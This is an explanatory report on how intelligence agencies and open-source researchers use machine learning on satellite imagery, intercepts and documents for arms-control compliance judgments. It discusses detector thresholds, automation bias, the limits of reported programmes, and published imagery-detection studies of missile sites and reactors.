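# Machine-learning tools in intelligence analysis and automation bias in compliance judgments

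## What is a compliance judgment, and where do machine-learning tools enter it?

When states agree to limit their weapons or to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, each wants to know whether the others are complying. Specialists call the process of finding out verification. Intelligence agencies and international inspectorates collect evidence, officials compare it with the text of the agreement, and a government or an international body then decides whether a state has broken the agreement. Much of the evidence now consists of satellite images, intercepted messages and published documents, and there is more of it than any staff can read, so agencies have started using machine learning to sort it. A machine-learning model is software that extracts a pattern from many examples, such as how a missile launcher looks from above, and can then search for that pattern in material nobody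 has examined.

No state has yet used machine-learning tools to monitor compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence work among six possible layers of verification for such an agreement. Most of what researchers know about the tools comes from nuclear safeguards, military experiments and satellite imagery.

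### Monitoring, judgment and response

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. A compliance judgment is a conclusion, based on monitoring and other evidence, about whether the party is keeping the agreement. How to respond to a breach is a separate, political decision. A government may protest in private, accuse the party in public, leave the agreement or do nothing.

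Politics also enters the judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, describes the step at which one country decides whether another has complied as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty language does not always settle which activities it forbids and analysis almost always leaves some uncertainty. This slightly overstates the case, since whether a hall contains centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) is a question of fact that officials can get right or wrong. But officials seldom have all the facts, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

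In the United States, the intelligence agencies supply the facts and the State Department judges them against the treaty, with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. The department publishes the results annually in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). It uses "violation" only when the government has determined that a state broke its legal obligations, and "compliance concern" when it has grounds for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. In the 2025 edition, it finds that North Korea is violating its safeguards obligations. It concludes that the evidence does not support a finding of violation by Burma, but repeats its unease about the country's past nuclear work.

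Most of the raw information comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing that a state itself operates to check on other parties. The phrase entered treaty language with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a polite name for spy satellites, according to Arms Control Wonk's *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010). Treaties deliberately leave it undefined. The reasons Gleason (2020) lists include protecting sources and methods, leaving room for new technology, and keeping a would-be cheat guessing about what the other side can see. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty, because they also serve general intelligence. Checking a treaty requires narrower, more specific information, so a tool built for general intelligence may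 be searching for the wrong thing.

A state that relies on its own technical means can also judge compliance without anyone else's agreement. In February 2026, for example, a senior US official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*.

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, governments make the formal finding of non-compliance by voting on a report from technical staff. The agency's safeguards are the inspections and analysis it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its permanent staff, the secretariat, inspects facilities and studies satellite images. In 2021 it also maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras around the world, by the IAEA's own count. Under the Statute of the IAEA, inspectors report any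 non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the secretariat and passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which member states sit. The Board decides such questions by a simple majority of those voting. It calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's Board of Governors act when the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, because the negotiators doubted that inspectors could ever prove such a diversion. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so diversion has to look more likely than not. Before the Board concludes anything, it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure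 it. A state that has failed to declare nuclear material bears the burden of explanation, but a finding of non-compliance is not automatic. The Board considered undeclared material or activities in South Korea in 2004 and in Egypt between 2005 and 2008, and thought the breaches very serious, but did not find either state non-compliant. Carlson also notes, with some surprise, that the IAEA has no accepted definition of non-compliance.

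A machine-learning model can learn from overhead images what an enrichment plant tends to look like, but it could not learn to identify non-compliance from images alone, because that depends on what the state declared, how it answers questions and how much doubt the governments on the Board will accept.

A finding also does not determine when the response comes. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until nearly fifteen months later. The vote was 23 to three with eight abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

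### From satellite pass to accusation

To see where machine-learning tools enter this process, suppose that a state called Torvia has promised to declare all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. A rival state, Veland, suspects Torvia of secretly keeping an undeclared site.

Veland's satellites photograph Torvia every day and produce more images than its analysts can open. A model compares each image with earlier ones of the same place and puts those with the largest changes at the top of a queue. An analyst works down the queue until her shift ends, and the images at the bottom go unseen. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, present a similar arrangement as the way forward for nuclear monitoring, in which automated alerts flag changes at a facility and analysts then evaluate them, because there are now too many images to interpret one scene at a time.

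A picture near the top of the queue shows a new building in a mountain valley. Another model, trained on pictures of enrichment plants, scores the building 0.72 and flags it. The analyst sees a long, low hall with large cooling units and a fence, and agrees that it looks suspicious.

She asks for anything else on the valley. Software translates several thousand intercepted messages and ranks them by relevance. An order for vacuum pumps, which both enrichment plants and some food factories need, ranks near the top. The order feels to her like confirmation from a separate source, but she searched the messages only because of the flag, and software both translated the order and brought it to the top of her results.

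A language model then drafts the assessment from her notes, the images and the messages. In her notes, she described the building as "consistent with" an enrichment plant, but the model writes that it is a "likely" enrichment plant. She or a reviewer may catch the change, or both may miss it.

People carry out the remaining steps. Senior analysts sign the assessment. Veland's foreign ministry compares it with Torvia's obligations and judges that Torvia has broken its safeguards agreement, and the cabinet decides to say so before the Board of Governors. The IAEA secretariat asks Torvia for an explanation and for access. Torvia replies that the building is a freeze-drying plant for fruit and asks why anyone thought otherwise. To answer fully, Veland would have to trace the assessment back through the draft, the ranking, the translation and the score to the queue that first brought up the valley,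 and be willing to reveal each of these steps.

Some compliance work already uses machine learning routinely. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* reports that the IAEA applies it to satellite imagery and scientific publications to check whether states' declarations are complete. It also notes that the models need large, unbiased datasets and that someone could feed them faked images. Inspectors rely more on such remote evidence when they cannot enter facilities. After June 2025, the IAEA (2025) had no access to any safeguarded facility in Iran except the Bushehr power plant, and followed developments at the others through commercial satellite imagery and open sources.

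### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

The model that flagged the building in the valley is a detector, a trained model that marks an image, signal or text as containing or not containing the thing sought. It bases the mark on a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher the more closely the image resembles the training examples of the thing sought. People choose the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A score of 0.72 does not generally mean a 72 per cent chance that the building is an enrichment plant, though a hurried reader could easily take it that way.

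A false alarm is a flag on something innocent, and a miss is a real instance that the detector does not flag. Suppose Veland tests its detector on 200 images whose contents it knows, 100 of enrichment plants and 100 of other industrial buildings. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Plants flagged (of 100) | Misses | False alarms (of 100 other buildings) |
|---|---|---|---|
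| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 55 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the analysts spend almost no time on false alarms but miss half of the plants. At 0.3, they find nearly every plant, but the detector also flags more than half of the other buildings. The detector is the same in every row. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, whereas better training might reduce both.

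No threshold is technically correct, because the choice depends on how Veland weighs missing an enrichment plant against wasting hours or making a false accusation. That is a policy question, though an engineer may end up settling it. In the invented case, a threshold of 0.7 flags the freeze-drying plant, which scored 0.72. At 0.9 the plant isn't flagged, the analyst never searches the messages, and Veland makes no accusation. The test also makes the detector look better than it would in practice, because half of the test images contain an enrichment plant. In a real country, innocent buildings outnumber enrichment plants by many thousands to one, so the detector would raise far more false alarms for each plant it found.

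### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Whether a detector's false alarms and misses do any damage depends on the people who receive its output. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes users who become less vigilant about both the system and the task and, in severe cases, trust the system over contradictory evidence.

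An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as the analyst does if she accepts the flag on the freeze-drying plant without asking what else the building could be. An error of omission is failing to notice something because the machine did not flag it. The analyst would make this error if she opened an image that clearly showed an enrichment plant and moved on because nothing in it was flagged.

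Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office as one example. Its faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system was not AI, but the case is fairly close to a compliance judgment because an institution had to weigh a machine's record against the word of the accused, and it preferred the record despite substantial evidence against it.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice even though it is right. An analyst who has spent months dismissing mistaken flags on warehouses may also dismiss the one that marks a real plant. Kahn and colleagues treat the US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system as a case in which a bias against the automation caused harm. An agency that teaches its staff to distrust the software may therefore replace one error with the other. Researchers have tried to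 measure by experiment how often people make each error.

Bringing these tools into compliance judgments raises three worries. The first is that analysts, and the officials who read their assessments, will trust the tools too much and treat a flag as a finding. The second is that a detector learns from sites its makers could photograph and label, which are mostly sites that somebody has already found. Even a large plant may score low if its design or landscape is unfamiliar, and a state that means to cheat has a strong reason to build one like that. The third is that nobody will be able to explain the judgment afterwards. If Veland's analysts cannot reconstruct how a queue, a score, a translation and a draft led them to their conclusion, Torvia has nothing specific to answer, and the governments on the Board have nothing to check before they vote.

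## Which parts of intelligence analysis have agencies already automated?

Almost every piece of software in the Veland story has a counterpart in a real agency. US agencies use models to search satellite images, translate and sort intercepted messages, and summarise documents, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to have them help draft assessments. Most public information about this work comes from speeches by the people who run the programmes. They tend to talk about how fast the tools work and how many people use them, and seldom about how often the tools are wrong. The speeches also usually cover military targeting or general intelligence, so readers have to infer how far the same tools are used for treaty monitoring.

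### Satellite images and video

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the US military and the other intelligence agencies. Its best-known machine-learning tool, Maven, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project because the armed forces were collecting more drone video and satellite photographs than their staff could look at, and they wanted software to review the material first. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency took over the imagery parts of the project in January 2023. (GEOINT means geospatial intelligence, the analysis of images and mapping data.) The Pentagon's digital office runs a separate product, the Maven Smart System, in which the company Palantir combines imagery with many other kinds of military data.

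Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, explained the method in the Council on Foreign Relations' public interview *Transforming Terrain*. Experienced analysts label objects in images, and the model learns from the labels. It then searches new images and suggests candidates, and a person decides what each object is. Whitworth gave a deliberately imprecise figure for the objects' size, which works out to about one five-millionth of the picture.

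Analysts therefore no longer look at the images first, but they still identify what the model flags, and they now also train the model. This makes errors of omission easier, because nobody will study a building that the model did not flag unless they have another reason to open the image.

Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports that Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of the tool in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. He said that one targeting cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise. He also claimed that 20 people at Fort Bragg, using both Maven products, had matched or exceeded a targeting cell of 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. These are a director's figures about his own programme, and neither comparison shows whether the targets were the right ones. The second also spans two decades, so the software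 cannot account for the whole gain.

NGA says it has improved Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no test results with this claim, so outsiders cannot tell which objects the tests covered, in what weather, or which analysts the models were compared with. The agency has also launched a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, and aims to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability. The training data is limited too. In April 2024 an NGA official, Mark Munsell, said the government had modelled and labelled about 3 per cent of the planet, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). NGA has since planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling.

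NGA now produces some intelligence without any human involvement. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency labels intelligence that "has not been touched by human hands" as "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* describes the label as a matrix of which steps software performed. Software may have interpreted the image or only sent out the product. Software also fills in the label. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were reading so that they could ask further questions. NGA declined to publish the label or its full wording.

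Whitworth also stressed in the same talk that people need to double-check the models' final output, which is hard to reconcile with a product that nobody has touched. Perhaps staff check a sample, or check afterwards. The label would be of some use in a compliance judgment. An official in Veland who saw it on the picture of the valley would know that no analyst had yet looked at the building, but not how often the software mistakes a food factory for an enrichment plant. She might never see the label if an analyst had already copied the result into a longer assessment.

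The NGA programme closest to treaty monitoring is ASPEN, a five-year modernisation effort that began in May 2023. It aims to monitor known behaviour at known locations and to search for unknown behaviour at unknown ones. For a nuclear agreement, that would mean watching declared plants and looking for undeclared sites. The search for undeclared sites is much harder to automate because the agency has no example of what it wants to find. NGA describes ASPEN's goals but does not report how well either part works.

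NGA expects its data to nearly triple. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in two years, according to *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* (Edwards, 2026). Unless NGA's staff grows as fast as its data, software will have to choose a larger share of the imagery its analysts see.

### Intercepted speech and messages

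The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and electronic signals, and is more secretive than NGA about how it processes them. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group that was requesting records from the agency, quotes officials as saying that the NSA has used AI "for a very long time". The group says only that the NSA "may" use AI to process intercepted calls and text and to select new surveillance targets. The ACLU of Florida says the agency also uses AI to monitor its own analysts as they work.

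An opinion article published by The Cipher Brief in June 2026 describes an NSA programme called Human Language Technology, which automatically identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the small part that is relevant. The article gives no error rates for speaker identification or translation.

Software now does most of the listening and much of the first translation in this work, while people still decide what a message means. But an analyst who does not know the language cannot notice a bad translation unless the result looks odd. Suppose the Torvian order in the earlier example was for ordinary water pumps, and the software wrote "vacuum pumps". The English sentence would read well and fit what she already suspected, so she would have little reason to ask a linguist to look at the original.

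By September 2026, the NSA wanted software to do more of the sorting. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that it was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". He expected analysts to use AI soon to evaluate scattered information that now takes days or weeks to work through. The plan probably involves newer, more general models that can work across several kinds of data at once, since the NSA already sorts speech and text by machine.

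Officials also promise that people will check the results. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. But he described the check as a way to make sure the agency was obeying the law. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise describes staff giving final approval that AI systems comply with laws and regulations. A lawyer could approve a search as lawful without knowing whether the software's interpretation of the messages it found was accurate.

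In an older GovCIO Media article, *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, the agency's researchers name sorting large piles of documents as one of the most promising uses of AI. They also warn that an algorithm behaves unpredictably on data unlike its training data, a weakness that a cheating state could exploit in its messages as well as in its buildings.

### Documents and drafts

The CIA's first widely used language-model tool was Osiris, which works on open-source material, meaning public or commercially available information. Bajak reports that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across all 18 US intelligence agencies were using it to get annotated summaries and ask a chatbot follow-up questions. At that time it ran only on unclassified data. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend" because they invent things,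 and said that analysts had to know with certainty where each piece of information came from. Ewbank (2024), who had recently left her post as the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, stresses in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that Osiris "does not produce analytic products".

On this account, the analyst does less of the reading but still does all of the writing. But a summary also determines which information she sees. If the model leaves out the one article in which a Torvian newspaper describes the opening of a fruit-processing plant, she will not notice unless she goes back to the sources.

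One comparison with human work in the record resembles a compliance case. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency hired the company Rhombus Power to trace illicit Chinese trade in the opioid fentanyl, mostly through internet and dark-web data. The operation found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce than human analysts had found alone. US officials shared the results with the Chinese authorities and urged them to crack down. Bajak does not report how many of the additional people and companies turned out to be guilty of anything, which the Chinese authorities would have needed to know. The longer list could reflect a lower threshold for suspicion rather than better detection.

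In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Accounts differ on how much humans were involved in the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP, the think tank that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted".

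A technologist who attended wrote in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) that the report was a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. His post is enthusiastic and a weak source. If he is right, the software may have written up what a human source reported, which is a much smaller step than weighing evidence and reaching a judgment. The public accounts do not give the report's subject or explain how anyone checked it, so the report is poor evidence that a machine can write an assessment of another state's conduct.

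Next, Ellis said, the CIA will build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, the rules for sourcing, reasoning and stating confidence. He said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Yet key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment, and often the only part a busy minister reads. Editing a machine's conclusion is a different job from working one out, and the change from "consistent with" to "likely" in the Veland story could easily happen at this point. Ellis also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

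The agency also lets analysts rehearse arguments with software. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders* describes a chatbot that imitates foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbot adds a step to analysts' work without replacing an existing one, and even a convincing imitation of Torvia's president is only an estimate of how he would respond.

### Services outside the United States

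Other countries' services have disclosed much less publicly. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, but doesn't say for what. Sir Richard Moore, its former chief, spoke at the same Washington summit as Ellis about how AI shortens the time between collecting battlefield information and acting on it. Ewbank writes that Russia's military is developing AI to analyse data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, and that China uses it to combine many sources into a single intelligence picture. She is a former official of a rival service, and her short survey doesn't describe particular tools. Her account suggests that both sides in a future dispute over an agreement may present evidence sorted by machines.

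### The pace of adoption

In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that acquiring a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, and the security assessment at least nine more. The agency had now completed nearly 400 acquisitions of all kinds in six months. Ratcliffe said that it would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went rather than wait for perfect solutions, and that only people can decide which path to follow.

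In June 2026 President Trump ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). It also reports that the NSA planned to open a mission centre for AI from October and have it fully working in January 2027. Guidelines issued around the time of the order did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). The report adds that people now initiate action, but the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI do so while people monitor it.

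One risk of relying on these systems became clear in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) describes a breach of an unclassified system that analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to study open-source material. NGA was reportedly hit at the same time. Nobody has publicly established who the attackers were. The documents in the system were not secret, but a government that read the analysts' searches could learn which parts of its territory interested the Americans and, perhaps more usefully, which did not.

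Checking finished work has changed least. According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may receive a machine's correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources and for approval to publish. Faster collection can overwhelm these reviewers, who are also the people most likely to catch a bad translation or an overconfident draft. Some insiders want to automate more. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that the intelligence agencies may become obsolete unless they radically change their processes.

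## What have open-source nonproliferation researchers found with deep learning on imagery?

NGA does not publish Maven's error rates, and the NSA does not publish those of its translation software. For error rates, outsiders have to turn to open-source researchers, who run similar searches on commercial images and publish the results, including the mistakes. These researchers use only material that anyone can legally obtain, and they try to find out which states are building nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. Several of their models use deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns which features of an image matter without being told.

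Some open-source nonproliferation researchers work at university centres, such as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, or the Center for Geospatial Intelligence at the University of Missouri. Others work at US national laboratories such as Sandia, which publish part of their research, or at non-profit groups such as the Federation of American Scientists. IAEA officials publish too, and the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018) includes papers by them alongside others from Sandia, King's College London and the Jülich Research Center in Germany.

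The best of these researchers are very good even without machine learning. In 2010 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and his colleague Robert Norris estimated from public documents that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. As they were about to publish, the government declassified the real number, 5,113. Korda (2026), who tells this story in *Eyes in the Sky*, has no reason to play down his own colleagues' success, but anyone can check the two numbers. He adds that diplomats like such estimates because they can discuss them with foreign counterparts without revealing secrets.

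### The search for Chinese missile sites

Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri published the most complete test of machine search in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017). They studied how much time a neural network could save people searching a very large area for one kind of object. The technology is now old, but few later publications report the whole process in such detail.

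A surface-to-air missile site usually has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, which makes it fairly easy to recognise from above. The group chose a stretch of south-eastern China opposite Taiwan, about 94,000 square kilometres of land, roughly the size of Hungary. It trained the network on 94 Chinese sites outside that area and on pictures of ordinary land five kilometres from each one. That is very few examples for deep learning, so the researchers rotated, mirrored and shifted the pictures to make nearly 900,000 variants. They also started from a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million everyday photographs.

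In tests the network classified 98.2 per cent of images correctly. A similar network trained on 2,209 sites from around the world scored about 96 per cent. Marcum and colleagues attributed the difference to Chinese sites looking more alike. A small set of examples can therefore be enough if new sites resemble those in the set.

For the search, a computer cut the images into 19.7 million overlapping squares and the network scored each one. The researchers set the threshold at 0.99 because they thought 0.5 would produce far too many false alarms. The network flagged about 9,300 squares, and a second program grouped neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidate locations, of which only 15 were missile sites.

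False alarms outnumbered real sites by more than 130 to one, even though the network did better in the real search than its tests had predicted. At this threshold, it had wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the empty squares in the tests, but it flagged only about 0.05 per cent of all squares in the search. The search covered so many empty squares that even this rate produced thousands of flags.

People then reviewed the candidates one at a time, pressing a key to accept or reject each. For comparison, three students with some experience of satellite images had searched the whole area by eye.

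| Who searched | How | Real sites each person found (of 16) | Wrong identifications | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with imagery experience | By eye | 15, 12, 14 | 0, 2, 0 | 60 hours |
| Four beginners | From the network's list | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 42 minutes |
| Two people with long experience | From the network's list | 15, 15 | 0, 0 | 43 minutes |

After a small correction for areas that only the students covered, Marcum and colleagues calculate that the beginners worked 81 times faster with almost identical accuracy. They spent a little over a second on each candidate and still removed nearly all the false alarms. Their more common mistake was rejecting a real site. One beginner rejected four real sites that the network had flagged, and another rejected one. The researchers had expected such slips, since people who press the same key hundreds of times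 tend to press it once too often, and had provided a key for going back.

None of the six reviewers found the sixteenth site, because it never appeared on their screens. The network had scored it 0.99999 but flagged only one square there, and the grouping program discarded lone flags as noise. The three students, who had no software to help them, all found the site. Reviewers can't correct an omission when the software has already removed the evidence, and here the cause was a minor processing rule that the researchers could easily have set differently.

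The figure of 81 counts only human labour. It leaves out about 23 hours of computing to prepare the training data and train the network, and another 13 to scan the images. There were only 16 real sites, so one person's poor performance can shift the averages. One of the two experienced reviewers was also a co-author of the paper and wrote the instructions for the other reviewers.

A bigger reservation is that missile sites are easy to look for. The students searched more than 1,500 square kilometres an hour. In *Detection via Persistence*, a Sandia presentation on monitoring nuclear sites from small satellites, Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019) estimate that a skilled analyst may cover only 100 to 250 square kilometres a day. The gap is probably due to the students needing to recognise only one shape, while an analyst looking for anything of nuclear interest has to consider every odd building.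 A reviewer also could not check 2,000 suspected enrichment plants at one a second, because most would look like factories.

Three years later, the Missouri group searched the same area again in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020). A newer network cut the list from about 2,100 candidates to 354 without losing any of the 16 sites. The group then trained extra detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and checked whether the parts appeared together at each candidate. This removed more than 85 per cent of the remaining errors, which left around 50 false alarms if they counted from the 354. The average rank of a real site also improved, from about 182 in the first study to about 63 in the second, but an analyst who stopped after the first page would still have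 missed some sites.

Cannaday and colleagues also calculate that a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, scanning small squares across 10,000 square kilometres, makes about 88,000 errors. They warn that people who have to clear that many errors soon tire of the tool and stop trusting it.

### Is the reactor running?

In *Inferring the Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities with Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in the 2018 special issue, Gastelum and Shead of Sandia took up a question closer to the IAEA's daily work, whether a nuclear power plant is operating. They used photographs taken from the ground, reasoning that a plant with a curved cooling tower and a plume of steam above it is probably running. If a model could spot both in online pictures, it could compare its findings with a state's declaration and alert an analyst when they disagreed.

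Researchers collected 4,460 photographs from Flickr and labelled them by hand. Before training a model, they tested whether a steam plume from a cooling tower shows that a nuclear plant is running. They used 236 pictures taken near 22 US nuclear sites and official records of which plants were producing power on the day. Going by the hand labels alone, the plant was running in 96 per cent of the pictures with a plume and idle in 89 per cent of those without one. Weather or the time of day can hide the steam, and some towers belong to a different plant. The Beaver Valley nuclear station, for instance, stands next to a coal-fired plant with three towers of the same shape.

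These figures limit how accurate any model that relies on the same clue can be. Gastelum and Shead built two versions of their model. Both were right about 95 per cent of the time when they classified a plant in an image as running, but only 66 and 71 per cent of the time when they classified it as idle.

Classifying a running reactor as shut down is the more worrying mistake if a state has declared the reactor closed, because the software's output would match the false declaration and no analyst would get an alert. The test was also relatively easy because it used only US plants with the right kind of tower, photographed by members of the public who could get near them. Few people post pictures of a secret reactor, and a plant cooled by sea water needs no tower.

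Gastelum and Shead present the tower and plume as a demonstration and expect real use to need subtler signs. They say the model's confidence scores are not probabilities. Sandia later tested how people behave when doing safeguards tasks with an unreliable detector.

### Buildings, and larger models

More recent work returns to overhead imagery for a more modest task, tracing the outline of every building. It uses segmentation, which gives each pixel a label such as "building" or "road". Comparing the labels from two dates shows what has appeared or disappeared, and should be less affected by shadows and seasons than comparing the images directly.

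In *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery*, Larson and Laffite (2022) of the IAEA describe a system for finding changes in infrastructure on satellite images. They note that earlier building detectors had concentrated on cities, whereas the buildings at nuclear facilities vary greatly in size and type.

In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem by adding their own training images of well-known nuclear complexes. They tested the model on other nuclear facilities, photographed by different satellites, and report that it extracted most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. They expect it to save analysts much work. *Change detection using deep learning based semantic segmentation* describes a similar method that also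 tracks roads and small objects, because a state preparing a nuclear test has to move equipment.

A model like this could show Veland's analyst that a hall of a certain size appeared in the valley between March and June. It could not show her whether the hall was for enrichment or fruit, because the researchers trained it to find buildings, not to identify their purpose. I would not call this limit a defect, because a tool that detects only new buildings leaves the analyst to work out their purpose and makes it harder to mistake the software's output for a finding.

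The newest approach starts from a foundation model, a large model trained on a huge general collection of images and then adapted to a particular task with a much smaller set. The Missouri and Sandia groups had done something similar with everyday photographs. Developers now also train such models on satellite images from the start. In a 2026 working paper, Kim adapted one called Satlas to map land cover in North Korea, such as fields and built-up areas, from free European images with ten-metre pixels.

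Kim measures accuracy by dividing the area on which the model and the reference labels agree by the total area that either of them marks. The average across all types of land was 0.71. For example, farmland would get that score if the model and the labels each marked 100 hectares and agreed on 83 of them. This is respectable for a country that researchers cannot visit. But because they cannot visit, Kim had to make the training labels from sharper satellite images, and nobody could check the labels on the ground. Mapping farmland is also a very different task from finding undeclared sites.

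*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives a cautious assessment of the field as a whole. It finds early promise in systems that combine thermal images with AI, but considers detection without human help difficult because states deliberately hide signs of proliferation. It also finds little systematic research on AI and proliferation in general.

### Finds made by eye

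The discoveries that made open-source analysts famous owed little to deep learning. Some years ago Kristensen used details in a short Chinese state television clip of a military exercise to locate a missile training area that outsiders had not identified. China was building a new type of silo there under inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept off the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they also revealed where the silos were. In 2021 Korda and other researchers looked for the same kind of dome and, within a month, found three more fields across northern China with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds.

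A detector could have done the second step. Once Kristensen knew that a dome meant a silo, the task was much like the Missouri search, with a distinctive object to find across a vast area, and a network might have finished in days. It would presumably have flagged some tennis courts too, but an analyst could have dismissed those quickly. However, the researchers had only one training area to draw examples from, probably with far fewer than 94, and they found all three fields within a month of one another without a model. A detector could not have done the first step, because until somebody connected the domes with missiles, there was nothing to train it to find.

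In the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management, researchers from Project Alpha at King's College London describe a find that began with trade data rather than images. They used the data to identify front companies that they believed were buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme, which led them to a suspected centrifuge plant under construction.

The Saudi case is a better argument for automation, since the analysts knew about the site but rarely checked it. In 2013 an analyst writing in Janes, a defence publisher, identified a missile base near Dawadmi. The James Martin Center gave it low priority and looked again only every few years, when Google Earth had new images. In 2018 its staff noticed large new construction, which they judged to be a Chinese-supplied factory for ballistic missiles. US officials confirmed in late 2019 that the intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion.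 No international law forbids such a factory, but members of Congress took a close interest.

Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, an article by the center's own analysts, shows that they could have seen the construction by late 2014 in free Landsat satellite images. Each pixel in those images covers 30 metres, so buildings are almost invisible to the human eye. The analysts ran a commercial change-detection program on two of the images, but it picked up only shadows. They got a better result with a method much simpler than deep learning, in which software sorted the pixels into 30 classes by the light they reflected. One class contained most of the buildings and some disturbed earth, and it had grown a great deal in eighteen months.

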